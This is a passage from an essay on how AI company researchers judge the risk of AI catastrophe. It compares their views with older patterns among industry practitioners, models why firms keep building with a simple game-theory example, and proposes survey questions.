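The surveys find only small and mixed differences between company researchers and academics in how they judge the risks of AI, and in the interviews the academics were the calmer group. Neither result resembles the older pattern among American toxicologists, in which those in industry were much calmer than those at universities.

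If the older pattern held, managers would be calmer than other staff, as they were about most hazards at the Korean nuclear plants. Marks reports the opposite, and the petition's signers include the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. But senior people may sign more readily because they risk less by speaking out. In young companies they are also the people who joined first, when fear of AI may have been a more common reason to join. If that explains their concern, concern should correlate with when people joined rather than with their rank, which a survey could easily check.

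Selective exit is the tendency of worried staff to leave. Coxon left, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, now works for a nonprofit and has called for the companies to "just slow down". But Hubinger, Marks and Nanda stayed. If departures like Coxon's become common, frontier companies will look more like the older industries.

The remaining prediction is that people will be more optimistic about the hazards they control. Coxon's account of Anthropic supports it, but nobody seems to have asked staff to rate the risks from their own company and from its rivals separately.

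On balance, the older pattern does not describe the staff who have spoken publicly. Some of them put the chance that their industry will kill everyone at one in ten, an estimate few nuclear engineers have given for their own industry. The pattern may still describe quieter staff. The gap could also show up in how staff compare their own company with others and in what they are willing to do about the risk.

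### Expecting a disaster and building anyway

Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, asks why people are building something they think could destroy the world. One answer is that they expect someone else to build it if they stop. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses this choice with game theory, considering whether a party should start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same decision.

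A much simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how a high estimate can go with building. Suppose an AI company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster if it builds the technology first and a 20 per cent chance if a less careful rival does. If neither builds it, there is no danger. Let *q* be the chance that the rival stops if the company stops. The risk is then

if the company builds: 10 per cent

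if the company stops: (1 − *q*) × 20 per cent.

If *q* is 0.3, stopping carries a 14 per cent risk of disaster, so a company that wants only to avoid disaster should build. If *q* is 0.6, the risk falls to 8 per cent and the company should stop. The turning point is 0.5. The company's 10 per cent estimate does not settle the matter, because the decision also depends on the danger from the rival and on whether the rival would stop.

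Much of the public dispute is about *q*. According to Axios, the Trump administration holds that the United States can't pause because China won't, which amounts to putting *q* near zero. The petition asks for tools that would raise *q*, since rivals are more likely to stop if each can check that the others have. Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how much their rivals force them to keep going.

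Perceived control affects the other numbers. If the company's true risk were 18 per cent instead of 10, it should stop whenever *q* was above 0.1. A company that overestimates its own caution will therefore build in many cases where it should stop, even if it gives a very high risk figure for AI as a whole. That high figure can hide the company's optimism about itself, which is a version of the older pattern among practitioners.

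Individual employees face a similar problem. One engineer's resignation barely slows a company that can hire a replacement, so a worried engineer may think that leaving would only remove a careful person from the company. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, an online proposal, suggests a pledge to walk out that would take effect only if a set condition was met, so that nobody had to leave alone. It would count researchers at American and Chinese companies and would begin with a survey of their views. People may also keep building because they expect enormous benefits, such as cures for diseases, that they think are worth the risk. Or they may put the risk at 10 per cent without feeling it, just as most people don't feel their own risk of dying in the next decade.

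The older rating surveys were not designed to detect any of this. They asked nuclear, chemical and offshore staff how dangerous, likely or controllable a hazard was, and researchers usually inferred that people who kept working had judged the danger small or got used to it. An AI researcher who answered "very dangerous" on the same scale would look like an opponent of the technology.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey in which most of the national security professionals put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in the pursuit of global AI leadership. It would help to ask company staff the same question, because their answers would show how many were working on something whose risk exceeded their own limit. Researchers would also need to ask each person, anonymously, to estimate the probability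 of disaster in three cases: their own company goes ahead, it stops and its rivals go on, or everyone stops.
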